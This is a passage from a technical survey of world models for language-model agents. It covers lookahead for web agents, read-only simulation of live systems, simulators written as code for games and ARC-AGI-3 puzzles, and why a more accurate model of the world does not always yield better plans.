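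The model predicted the next position correctly for nearly every chess puzzle position tested, and for 99.6% of randomly generated boards that would never occur in a normal game. At that rate, ten predictions in a row would all be right about 96% of the time. The model played steadily better as the amount of search increased.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating (Elo) |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
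| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

The first and last rows differ by 286 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 84% for the higher-rated one against the other. The ratings do not account for time, and the search would be too slow for the fast games on which Schultz and colleagues based the scale.

These results show that a transformer can predict text states accurately enough for a search of thousands of simulations. The model started from random weights and learned only from game records, so the results are not evidence that general knowledge from text is enough. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, provided the values for its training positions. No comparable program can estimate how close a half-finished web task is to success, and Schultz and colleagues leave open how to obtain good value functions for general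 conversation. Even among board games, their model had not learned to track positions well enough in Hex, so a game program supplied the transitions there.

Another version of the model was trained to carry out the search itself. Given a search depth and width, it writes the moves, the resulting positions and their values as one long text, then chooses a move. Playing strength increased with the size of the tree it wrote, up to two moves deep and four wide. In one position, the model first favored a wrong move, but found the only winning one after writing out the replies to its top three candidates.

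## Short lookahead and checking actions before taking them

In Koh and colleagues' experiments on real web pages, more than half of the benefit of search came from looking a single step ahead. An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need a search tree. It proposes a few actions, predicts and scores the result of each, takes the action with the highest score, and repeats the process from the page that actually loads. Control engineers call this model predictive control. With three candidate actions, one decision can take as few as eight calls to a language model, compared with 900 for the modest tree search in the previous section. One call proposes the actions, one discards irrelevant ones, three predict the results, and three score them.

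### One shopping task, two systems

Two systems from late 2024 applied this loop to websites. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, which can use GPT-4o for every part of the loop. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a "world-model-augmented" (WMA) agent, which uses a smaller model trained to make the predictions.

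In an example from Gu and colleagues, an agent on a shopping site is choosing between clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. These actions remain after WebDreamer uses a separate prompt to remove proposals that look irrelevant. For each one, GPT-4o is given a screenshot and describes in words how the page would change. To look further ahead, it proposes a next action on the predicted page and describes its result.

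GPT-4o then judges whether each imagined sequence completes the task (1 point), is on the right track (0.5) or is wrong (0). WebDreamer averages the points over several simulations and judgments. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, which three judgments of "complete" and two of "on track" would give. The agent clicks on it, looks at the new page, and repeats the process.

On the same page, WMA would sample 20 actions from its policy and keep the three most frequent. Its world model, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, describes what each action would change. Another fine-tuned Llama model estimates how much of the task would be complete after each action, and WMA takes the one with the highest estimate.

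Chae and colleagues trained the world model on about 14,000 transitions that GPT-4o-mini collected on the test websites while following invented instructions. A program matched the elements of each page before and after an action and listed what appeared, disappeared or changed. A language model turned the list into a short description, which became the training target.

The table shows success rates with GPT-4o as the agent. Tree search here means Koh and colleagues' method, which visits real pages.

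| System and benchmark | Agent alone | One-step lookahead | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebDreamer, VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| WebDreamer, Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | 26.0% | 37.0% | not feasible |
| WebDreamer, Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) | 20.2% | 25.0% | not feasible |
| WMA, WebArena (812 tasks) | 12.8% | 16.6% | 19.2% |

The two benchmarks in the middle rows use live websites, which a tree search cannot reset. On WebArena, tree search also started from a stronger agent, which succeeded 15.0% of the time without search. Lookahead therefore recovered most of the benefit of visiting real pages, in much less time. On VisualWebArena's shopping site, a task took 88 seconds for the agent alone, 179 with WebDreamer and 786 with tree search. WMA took 140 seconds per task, compared with 748 for tree search. Tree search also cost 6.8 times as much in model fees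 as WMA, but Chae and colleagues attribute this to the images it processes.

Some of the improvement could come from choosing among several proposed actions rather than from predicting their outcomes. Gu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o score the actions directly, which worked only slightly better than the agent alone and much worse than the full system. In a similar test of WMA on 200 tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, success was 18.0% without predictions and 22.0% with them, a difference of eight tasks. When a prompted GPT-4o-mini made the predictions instead of the trained model, success was 17.5%, no better than without predictions. With a model trained to write out the whole next page, success fell to 14.5%.

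GPT-4o's predictions helped WebDreamer without additional training, but smaller models needed that training. With Qwen2-VL-7B as the world model, WebDreamer succeeded on 17.2% of the VisualWebArena tasks, slightly less than the agent without a world model. After training on 3.1 million transitions from random browsing, the same model raised success to 21.9%.

Chae and colleagues argue that language models of that time had no world model of the web. When they asked four models to pick the real next page from two options, the average accuracy was 54.75%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did little better than chance. Mei and colleagues later measured 81% for the same model in a very similar test, so the low figure may be largely due to the choice of pages and the prompt.

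### Why looking further ahead helped less

Gu and colleagues also tested WebDreamer with two and three steps of lookahead on Online-Mind2Web. It still did better than the agent alone, but the gain was smaller than with one step, mainly because GPT-4o tended to simulate next actions that would advance the task even if the predicted page did not offer them. In the shopping example, it might make up a link to disk drives on the "Office Products" page and simulate clicking it. The "Office Products" and "Electronics" branches would then both end at a disk drive, so their scores would no longer show which click was better.

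A bias toward predicting success is worse for a planner than random error. Averaging over several simulations reduces independent noise in the predictions, but it does not remove a bias that every simulation is likely to share.

Chae and colleagues sorted 50 of WMA's wrong predictions by type. In 42% of them, the world model invented something that would not be there, such as products the shop did not sell. Another 26% showed a poor grasp of how web pages work. In one case, the agent typed a new query into a search box without deleting the old text, and the world model predicted results for the new query alone. A further 24% were correct but too vague to be useful. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, WMA raised the success rate on map tasks from 11.6% to 22.3%, but on shopping tasks only from 18.8% to 19.3%. Chae and colleagues suggest that varied search results make shopping sites harder for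 the world model to learn, which is consistent with the poor prediction of search results in WebShop.

With a fixed budget, considering more actions may be better than looking further ahead. WMA succeeded 17.1% of the time with three candidate actions and one step of lookahead, 19.6% with three actions and three steps, and 20.5% with nine actions and one step. However, because errors accumulated in imagined pages, the three-step version took real actions to move from one step to the next. Some of its failures occurred because the numbers that identify page elements changed when a page reloaded. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about how deep a purely imagined search could go. That probably depends on what the model knows about the site, since tutorials let Mei and colleagues' agent benefit from slightly longer lookahead.

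### Checking a purchase before making it

An agent can undo most mistakes on a website, such as opening the wrong category, so it needs predictions mainly for the few actions it cannot undo. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues tested this use of a world model in WebShop, where buying a product ends the task. The agent browses the real shop as usual. When it is about to buy, the world model predicts the outcome, and the agent completes the purchase only if the model predicts success. Otherwise, the agent continues shopping. The table shows success rates for different limits on the number of checks per task.

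| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

Checking helped every agent, although the gains for the strongest ones are small and may be partly due to chance. A check can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose an agent picks the right product 30% of the time, and the world model approves 90% of right purchases and 40% of wrong ones. Approved right purchases then make up 27% of all proposals, and approved wrong ones make up 28%. If the agent can keep trying until a purchase is approved, and each attempt is as good as the first, its success rate rises from 30% to 27/55, or 49%. When the model mistakenly rejects a right purchase,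 the agent only has to browse some more.

In this simple model, more checks never lower the success rate. But GPT-4-turbo's success rate fell from 33.3% with two checks to 25.6% with fifty, so its later attempts must have been worse than its first. Li and colleagues explain that each rejection adds text to the agent's history and changes how it behaves, so it moves further from the runs used to train the world model. They recommend between two and ten checks.

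The arrangement suits irreversible actions because the world model has to predict only one step from a real page. In WebShop, a purchase always ends the task, so the model only has to predict whether the product meets the request. The test therefore provides more evidence about reward prediction than about transition prediction. Deleting a customer's account would be harder to check because the consequences could be spread over many records.

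A world model can do more than veto an action. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe systems that rank several proposals and others that send all of them back for revision. FOREAGENT ranks proposals for machine-learning experiments that take hours to run. It predicts which of two programs will perform better and, when it is confident enough, runs only that one. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) presents WAC, an agent that revises its proposals. If a judge has little confidence in any of the simulated outcomes, WAC gets the actions back with the judge's reasons and proposes new ones. On VisualWebArena, this worked better than ranking alone.

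Revising a single proposed action helps less than choosing among several. Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini propose one action on map tasks, read the predicted result, and revise the action if necessary. This raised success from 11.6% to 13.4%, compared with 22.3% when WMA chose among three actions.

### Looking things up before predicting

To compare complete plans for a job in a company's databases, a language model must make a long series of predictions, many of which depend on records it has never seen. An agent could instead try each plan in its own copy of the system, but companies often cannot copy a shared workspace because it is too large or access is restricted. Plans that run side by side in the live system interfere with one another, for example when one plan deletes a file that the others need.

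*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that can consult the live system without changing it. The method, Agentic World Modeling (AWM), is unrelated to the survey with a similar title. Before predicting how the system would reply to a step such as refunding an order, the simulator can make up to six read-only queries, for example to open a file, list a folder or look up a database record. After each answer, it decides whether to look up something else or make its prediction. It can also run Python code, for example to compute the exact text of a document after a replacement, so that the language model does not have to retype it.

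The same language model acts as agent and simulator. It writes several complete plans, each based on the simulator's replies, and then scores them. Only the best plan runs in the live system. The live data doesn't change until then, so if a plan cancels an order in simulation, the database still lists the order as active. The simulator has to combine the live data with the plan's simulated changes.

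Li and colleagues give a theoretical argument for choosing the queries one at a time. Say that a customer's record identifies an account, the account identifies a policy, the policy identifies an exception, and the exception decides whether the refund goes through. Each of the first three records could point to any of ten others. A simulator that reads them in order needs four reads, three to follow the pointers and one for the exception itself. A simulator that has to choose all its reads in advance faces 10³, or 1,000, possible final records. In general, with D lookups, K options at each, an answer of β bits and a permitted error rate of δ:

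- reads chosen one at a time: at most D + 1
- reads chosen in advance: at least (1 − δ − 1/β) · Kᴰ

For an error rate of 10% and a 100-bit answer, the second bound is 0.89 × 1,000, or 890 reads. The bound holds because M blindly chosen reads include the right final record with probability at most M/1,000, and the other final records contain no information about it. Six such reads would find it 0.6% of the time.

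The researchers acknowledge that this is a worst case. If the request already contains the order number, a simulator can pick the right record immediately. They also tested a version of AWM that had to choose its six reads in advance. Its success rate was about 5 to 16 points lower, with the largest drops on the most complex tasks. But in seven of the eight groups of tasks, two quite different language models had the same drop, to within rounding. That would be a strange coincidence, so this test deserves little weight until someone repeats it.

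The main experiments used three benchmarks: τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer; AppWorld, which has nine everyday apps; and OfficeBench, which has office software. The comparisons included SIMIA, a prompted simulator that predicts each reply from a fixed description of the environment, and the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen-AgentWorld, a trained simulator. The table shows real success rates for Qwen3.5-35B when it chose among 16 plans.

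| Tasks | SIMIA | Qwen-AgentWorld | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | 52.0% | 64.0% | 76.0% |
| τ-bench, retail | 14.0% | 62.3% | 79.8% |
| AppWorld, easiest level | 31.8% | 53.5% | 64.3% |
| AppWorld, hardest level | 6.2% | 13.2% | 33.3% |
| OfficeBench, one app | 24.7% | 67.7% | 72.0% |
| OfficeBench, three apps | 7.1% | 33.0% | 42.0% |

AWM beat SIMIA by an average of 40.07 percentage points across all tasks, three language models, and settings with 1, 4 or 16 plans to choose from. It beat Qwen-AgentWorld by an average of 12.36 points, but that comparison covers only Qwen3.5-35B.

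Most of AWM's lead over SIMIA was already present with a single plan, before any comparison between plans. AWM succeeded 48.2% of the time and SIMIA 13.2%. Even a single plan depends on the simulator's replies. When a record was missing from SIMIA's prompt, the simulator sometimes returned an empty folder or no transactions, and the rest of the plan followed from that mistake. AWM could look up the real contents. It predicted 82.2% of replies correctly on OfficeBench and 41.1% on AppWorld, compared with 5.9% and 6.9% for SIMIA. Comparing 16 plans raised AWM's success rate by 18.7 points and SIMIA's by 9.6, which suggests that extra plans help more when the simulator is accurate.

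AWM still did worse than trying the plans in separate copies of the real environment. With GPT-5.4 and 16 plans, the success rate on AppWorld was 65.3% with AWM and 93.7% with real copies. Making four predictions for each step and combining them raised AWM's rate to 77.8%.

The method needs permission to read the relevant data, and some facts, such as how a customer will answer a question, are not in any database. Another user may also change a record after the simulation but before the chosen plan runs, so an irreversible step would still need a final check.

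### When exact predictions do not help

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents a simulator that made no mistakes. This tests whether accurate predictions are all an agent needs, as AWM's results could suggest. The four interactive tasks were crossing a frozen lake on a grid, navigating a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. At each step, nine models that process both images and text could take a real action or try one in a clone of the environment. The table shows average success without and with the simulator, and the share of tasks in which a model used it at least once.

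| Model | Without simulator | With simulator | Tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |

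Of the seven models outside the GPT-5 family, six did worse with an exact simulator than without one, and one did equally well either way. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell further on every task. They also gave the models questions about images, with a video generator as an imperfect simulator. Five of the nine models used it for fewer than 1% of those questions, and GPT-5 never did. Having the simulator barely changed accuracy on the image questions.

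Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify why simulation helped or hurt. In the interactive tasks, agents often repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. Some misread the simulated result or lost track of the goal. Agents also tended to use the simulator to confirm one idea instead of comparing several. The researchers conclude that the agents lacked a sound way to decide what to simulate, how to interpret the result and when to act on it. Runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often, but the calls may not have caused the failures, because an agent that is already stuck is likely to ask for more simulations.

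The rules of the experiment may also have contributed to the decline, and they could hurt even an agent that interprets every simulated result correctly. A simulated step counts toward the same limit as a real one, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer real moves left. Each simulated action also starts from the current real state, so the agent cannot simulate a second move from the result of the first. This makes the simulator much less useful in Sokoban, where a bad push may not cause trouble until several moves later.

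Other experiments show that models can benefit from exact predictions when a program organizes the comparison. Chae and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose among ten actions on a web page. It picked the right one 53% of the time from the current page alone, and 73% when it also saw the page each action would lead to. In a test on recorded runs, Zhang and colleagues found that perfect predictions improved an agent's choice of actions, while unreliable ones made it worse than no predictions.

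An agent with a world model can fail because the predictions are wrong, because it doesn't ask for the right ones, or because it misuses good ones. Better prediction addresses only the first problem. WebDreamer and WMA avoid much of the second by always simulating a set of candidate actions and taking the one with the highest score.

### Choosing when and how far to look ahead

Simulating outcomes wastes effort when the next action is obvious. WebDreamer partly avoids this because its filter can keep a single action when that action is clearly the best, which leaves nothing to compare. Removing the filter lowered WebDreamer's success rate.

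Another option is to hide low-confidence predictions from the agent, as WorldEvolver's confidence filter does. In one test, GPT-5.4-mini completed 49.3% of ALFWorld tasks without a world model, 43.3% when given every prediction and 50.7% when given only the confident ones. In four such tests with this model, across two environments and two styles of agent, the filter always improved on showing every prediction. It mostly prevented harm from the world model's predictions. Compared with having no world model, it did better in two tests and worse in two, and Zhang and colleagues report overlapping confidence intervals in all four.

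Imagine-then-Plan, which Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in January 2026, also varies how far the agent looks ahead. Zhang and colleagues, who developed a competing system, tested a version called ITP-I. Agents using it did worse than agents without a world model in seven of eight settings. ITP-I also predicted the next observation less accurately than a plainly prompted model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to ITP-I adding too many imagined details.

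Qian and colleagues propose teaching agents these decisions through reinforcement learning, with the simulator as an optional tool. Rewarding only the final result gives little information about which simulations helped, while rewarding every call would encourage the agent to simulate all the time. They suggest rewarding a simulation for how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty and penalizing repeated calls.

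## Language models that write the simulator as code

In most of the systems described so far, the planner calls a language model to predict the result of every simulated action. A language model can instead write the transition function once, as a program that the planner runs whenever it needs a next state.

### One action in two notations

Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write actions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for classical planning problems. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which list the facts that become true or false. Putting an egg in a microwave could look like this:

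```
(:action put-in
  :parameters (?o - item ?c - container)
  :precondition (and (holding ?o) (at ?c) (open ?c))
  :effect (and (inside ?o ?c) (hand-empty)
               (not (holding ?o))))
```

To put an item in a container, the agent must be holding the item and standing at the container, which must be open. Afterward the item is inside and the agent's hand is empty. An ordinary planning program can use such action definitions, along with a starting state and a goal, to search for a plan without help from a language model.

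Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 write the actions one at a time from short descriptions, then go through them all again because it tended to miss preconditions on the first pass. For example, it might leave out the possibility that a piece of furniture is closed until it had written the action for opening furniture. A syntax checker and human reviewers pointed out the remaining errors. GPT-4 wrote 41 actions for a household robot and two standard planning domains, and Guan and colleagues used the corrected definitions to solve 48 planning tasks.

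The same rule takes a few lines of Python:

```
def put_in(state, item, container):
    if (state["holding"] != item or state["at"] != container
            or container not in state["open"]):
        return state                    # nothing happens
    new = copy.deepcopy(state)
    new["inside"][item] = container
    new["holding"] = None
    return new
```

Python can also express arithmetic, loops and scoring, so it suits whole games. *ByteSized32* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 one finished text game as a template and asked for a new game on another topic, such as washing dishes. Of 96 games, 28% ran without errors at first, and 57% did after GPT-4 had up to three chances to fix errors reported by Python. The researchers sampled sequences of up to three actions and found that only 51% were physically realistic. A typical violation would be taking food out of a closed fridge.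 A person could win 38% of the games. Both GPT-4 studies are now dated, but they established the two notations and the practice of sending error messages back to the model.

### Draft, test, correct, plan

Suppose the first draft of the function `put_in` doesn't check whether the container is open. In one recorded transition, the agent holds an egg in front of a closed microwave and tries to put the egg in, and nothing happens. When a test runs the draft on the same state and action, the draft puts the egg inside, so the test fails. The language model receives the error and rewrites the function. Once the program reproduces every recorded transition, a planner can search with it and find that the agent must open the microwave first. If a step of the plan has an unexpected result in the real kitchen, that step becomes another test.

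Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, applied this method to ten two-player games, four of which they invented. Their world models are programs, unlike Meta's Code World Model, which is a language model that predicts what programs do. For each game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules in English and records of five matches played with random moves. It then wrote Python functions for the legal moves, the next state, the rewards and what each player can see. Dice rolls and card deals count as moves by an extra player called chance, so the functions are deterministic.

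The system turned the recorded transitions into tests and sent failures back to Gemini. It kept several versions of the program and chose which to revise next, favoring those that passed many tests or had been revised only a few times. It stopped when a version passed every test or after about 500 calls to Gemini. Connect Four took an average of 2 calls, and backgammon took 17.

MCTS then ran on the finished program, with 1,000 simulations before each move. The opponents included Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, given the same rules and recorded games, and MCTS running on the game's true code. The table gives the written program's wins, draws and losses in 200 matches against each opponent, for the five games without hidden information.

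| Game | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Wins by forfeit | Against MCTS with the true code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5–195–0 | 0 | 0–200–0 |
| Connect Four | 200–0–0 | 3 | 97–0–103 |
| Backgammon | 200–0–0 | 200 | 15–0–185 |
| New tic-tac-toe variant | 182–1–17 | 0 | 125–0–75 |
| New chess variant | 200–0–0 | 189 | 67–73–60 |

Players forfeit if they fail to make a legal move in time, and the test setup doesn't give them a list of legal moves. Gemini forfeited every backgammon game and nearly every game of the chess variant, so those results are weak evidence about strategy. Connect Four and the tic-tac-toe variant are better evidence that search with the program beats Gemini's own choice of moves.

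Lehrach and colleagues describe Gemini's programs and the true code as about equally good for search in every game, but in backgammon Gemini's programs lost 185 of 200 games. Backgammon was also the only one of the five games in which they made errors on new test transitions, about 1 in 1,500. The researchers don't explain the defeats, but an error in an important rule could have caused them. In the tic-tac-toe variant, Gemini's programs had an extra advantage because Gemini had also written a function that scores unfinished positions.

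In card games, the search also needs a belief about the hidden cards. Gemini wrote another function that proposes a complete history of the game, including the hidden deals. If the deck is a jack, a queen and a king, and the player holds the king, the function might propose that the opponent received the jack. A test replays this history in the simulator and checks that the player would have seen the same things they saw in the actual game. It doesn't check that the function proposes the jack and the queen equally often, so the belief can be wrong even if every test passes.

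In games with hidden information, the programs did better than Gemini in the bargaining game and in Quadranto, an invented game, where they won 166 games and lost 26. Results varied widely in Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker. In another invented game, Hand of War, the programs won 68 games and lost 118. The method did not work for gin rummy. After 500 calls, the best programs still failed about a fifth of their tests, probably because scoring a hand takes several intricate steps. They beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited almost every game, and they forfeited 94% of their games against a search that used the game's true code.

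For these results, Gemini could see the hidden cards in the five recorded games, but not during play. Lehrach and colleagues also tried hiding the cards in the recorded games too. The tests then checked only that the proposed histories reproduced what a player had seen and that random play caused no errors. The proposed histories became less accurate, but the programs still beat or matched Gemini in most of the games.

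### When nobody supplies the rules

Gemini had the rules of each game in its prompt. In *Text2World*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can supply missing rules themselves. They collected 103 PDDL domains and described what each action does, for example that "move" takes a robot from one place to another, but left out its preconditions and effects. On its first attempt, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, had F1 scores below 60% for both preconditions and effects. Most errors were omissions. The scores may somewhat understate the models' ability, since a brief description can fit more than one sensible set of rules.

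Three rounds of correction using error messages raised the share of GPT-4o-mini's domains that were valid PDDL from 48.5% to 72.3%, but a syntax checker cannot detect a missing precondition. Similarity to the correct file also does not reliably show that a domain works. In later tests on the same benchmark, *Agent2World* (2025) reports that directly generated domains had a textual similarity of 82.8 out of 100, but only 45.5% were executable.

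An agent can instead discover rules by acting. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes one such system, TheoryCoder, which combines dynamics that a language model writes in Python with high-level actions that people specify. Its successor, TheoryCoder-2, also learns reusable abstractions for planning.

Much of the 2026 work uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do and what the goal is. The score for a completed level is 100 × (h/a)², up to a cap, where h is a human baseline and a is the agent's number of actions. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25. Experimenting in the game uses up actions, so an agent benefits from trying out ideas in a simulator first.

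Leading AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In May, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) described an agent that writes a simulator of each game as it plays. The agent checks the simulator against everything it has seen, simplifies the code and uses it to plan. A helper program carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the screen differs from the simulator's prediction. With GPT-5.5, the agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%.

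*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) adds a record of how each type of object has responded to each action. When the same action has had different effects in apparently identical situations, the agent looks for a condition that its program is missing. The system scored 78.4% with Claude Opus 4.8, and the paper compares this with 1.5% for the model alone. That comparison exaggerates the simulator's benefit. Lehmann and colleagues report that Opus 4.8 scored 4.8% on the same public games with the benchmark's standard setup, and 79.1% in their own system, which had no simulator, only good records and the ability to run code.

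Tycho, a system that Lehmann and colleagues built, shows how correcting the program can lead directly to a plan. In one game, the program predicted that the player could safely enter a patrol's cell because the patrol would move away. The move was safe, but the patrol exploded instead of moving away. GPT-5.6 Sol added a rule for such collisions, after which the program reproduced all 168 transitions in its test set. A search through 33 simulated states then found a 12-action route that removed two other hazards in the same way, and the agent followed it to the end of the level.

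Testing the simulator seems to matter more than merely having one. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared several versions of an agent using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Requiring the agent to maintain a simulator changed its score by between −7.7 and +4.1 points. The version that also had to simplify the simulator and check it against past observations scored highest in all four settings. That version also came with ready-made templates and testing tools, which may explain part of its advantage, and it used about two to three times as many tokens as an agent that kept only written notes.

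These scores are no longer a useful measure of the best agents. In an update to their study, Lehmann and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-6.2 (Sol and Astra), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 on the public games. All four averaged at least 98.7% with or without a simulator, though the GPT-6.2 models needed about 5% fewer actions with one. The games were public before these models came out, so the training data may have included material about the games.

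### What a program gains and gives up

A deterministic program returns the same output whenever it receives the same state and action. Its record that the microwave is open doesn't degrade over time, as a language model's may after many steps of text.

A simulator written as code also takes little compute to run. Each of the 1,000 simulations in Lehrach and colleagues' search could use ten random playouts to score a new position. If a playout took 20 moves, one decision would need 200,000 transitions. A small program can routinely compute that many, but calling a large language model for each one would be impractical. Lehrach and colleagues also trained policies inside their programs for 10 million steps each.

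A coded simulator can run fast enough to search every reachable state of a small world, and this can expose a wrong rule. In Tycho's program for another ARC-AGI-3 game, every piston extended downward. A search of all 6,888 reachable states found no way to win. Since the level had to be winnable, some rule was wrong. The agent guessed that pistons extend away from the surface they are attached to, and chose a plan whose first action would also test this. It finished the level in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

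When a program makes a wrong prediction, a person or a language model can find and change the faulty line. With a language world model, the error could come from the prompt, training or chance, and correcting one case may not correct similar ones.

The main drawback is that someone has to produce and test a new program for each environment, since a simulator of Connect Four cannot simulate chess. But the interface can stay the same. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions a game program needs, such as those that return the next state, the legal actions and the final rewards. Once these functions are correct, MCTS can run on a new game without additional training.

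Some dynamics also cannot be written as code, such as how a customer will respond to a refused refund or which products a shop's search will return next week. A program could apply the refund rules and call a language model for the customer's reply, but that part of the simulation would be as slow and unreliable as when a language model simulates everything.

### Wrong rules that pass the tests

If a simulator written by a language model lets an agent put eggs in a microwave while the door is closed, it will do so every time, and a planner will use the error whenever it saves a step. One recorded attempt to use the microwave with its door closed is enough to expose the error, but if the test data doesn't include one, the faulty program passes every test.

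Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured this problem in a small board game. He added a rule that decides some games by material, and left it out of the rules given to the language model. The rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. The program the model wrote passed all its tests on random games and was right about at least 98% of the states the planner visited. Yet a player planning with it won 40.4% of games against an otherwise equal opponent that used the true rules, compared with 49.5% in a fair match.

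If a rule comes into play in a share r of random games, the chance that N independent games all miss it is

(1 − r)ᴺ

If r = 2.5%, the chance of missing the rule is 88% with five games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used. It falls to 8% with a hundred games and below 5% with 119. For a rule that matters in one random game in a thousand, the chance of missing it is still 90% with a hundred games. Aguilar Martín estimates the expected harm by multiplying the chance of missing a rule by the rule's effect on the win rate.

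Better tests use the situations that a planner steers toward. In a hidden-information game that Aguilar Martín designed, a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games and then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with one played by a competent player exposed the fault.

An agent can run a similar test by comparing its program's predictions with what happens at every step of a plan, as Rodionov's first agent did. As in Sutton's maze, this catches rules that are too optimistic more readily than rules that wrongly forbid something. If the program requires an empty hand to open the microwave, the agent will always put the egg down first and never learn that it didn't have to.

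Tests on past transitions also cannot check a guess about a goal that the agent has never reached. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Tycho's program reproduced the movements of a gripper and blocks exactly, but the agent had to guess what counted as winning. It carried out long plans for one guess after another and took 314 actions without finishing a level. Another version of the agent completed all eight levels, so the game was not too hard.

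More examples do not always fix a missing rule. Aguilar Martín showed GPT-5.4 models transitions in which the omitted rule applied, but they still left it out of the program. He concludes that the models translate rules but do not infer them. The ARC-AGI-3 agents are a counterexample, since they had no rules to translate. A stronger model does not fully explain the difference, because Rodionov's first agent also used GPT-5.4 and finished eight games. A likely reason for the difference is that the agents could analyze their records with code and choose actions to test a guess, while Aguilar Martín's models mostly received examples and error messages.

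### Whether the author has a world model

In their survey, Li and colleagues say that a language model doesn't have a world model just because it writes a correct simulator. They call the language model the "author" and the program, together with the computer that runs it, the world model. This fits the usual definition, since the program returns the next state, which the language model may be unable to do reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote programs for the chess variant that made no errors on the test transitions, yet it forfeited nearly every game when it had to choose its own moves.

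One argument for treating a language model that writes a simulator as a world model is that writing the program requires knowledge of how the world works. A model that writes the rule "the container must be open" without being told has made a correct prediction about every closed container. In *ByteSized32*, Wang, Todd and colleagues present code as a more formal way to examine a language model's knowledge of the world. A model might express that knowledge more reliably as a general rule than through separate predictions, which also require it to track every object.

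The strength of this argument depends on where the rules came from. Lehrach and colleagues put them in the prompt, so a correct program mainly shows that the model translated them accurately into code. Text2World left them out, so the model had to supply the preconditions from its own knowledge, and even the best model did this poorly. On ARC-AGI-3, the agents worked out many of the rules during play, which shows that a language model can help build a world model it did not have at the start.

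A planner with a finished program gets its predictions from that program. But if the agent encounters an object the program doesn't cover, it has to rely on the language model's own predictions until it has gathered enough evidence to write a new rule.

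## Why better prediction does not always mean better plans

Next-state accuracy counts every error equally, but only some errors change what a planner does. In Aguilar Martín's board game, the written program was right about at least 98% of the states the planner visited, but the planner lost more often because of one missing rule. Language world models can fail in the same way, and they can also support good plans despite many errors.

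### Errors that change a choice

Yang and colleagues give an example with two options, A and B, whose true values are 80 and 100. If a model values A correctly but predicts 200 for B, it is off by 100, yet the planner still picks B, the better option. If the model instead predicts 70 for B, it is off by only 30, but the planner picks A. For a single choice, only the order of the predicted values matters. Since the true values differ by 20, the planner will choose correctly if each prediction is off by less than 10. With larger errors, the result depends on their direction.

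In a tree search, the predicted 200 would also affect earlier decisions. If another branch is worth 150, the planner will reject it in favor of the branch that leads to B, and get only 100. An exaggerated value that is harmless at one level of the tree can therefore cause a worse choice at the level above.

*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tests 48 models of a small grid world, with varying amounts of noise in details that are relevant to the decision and in details that are not. Two of the models had total errors within 1% of each other, but their success rates differed by 60 percentage points with the same planner, which looked four steps ahead. Small errors in the relevant coordinates did no harm because rounding to the nearest cell removed them, but success collapsed once the errors were large enough to put the planner in the wrong cell.

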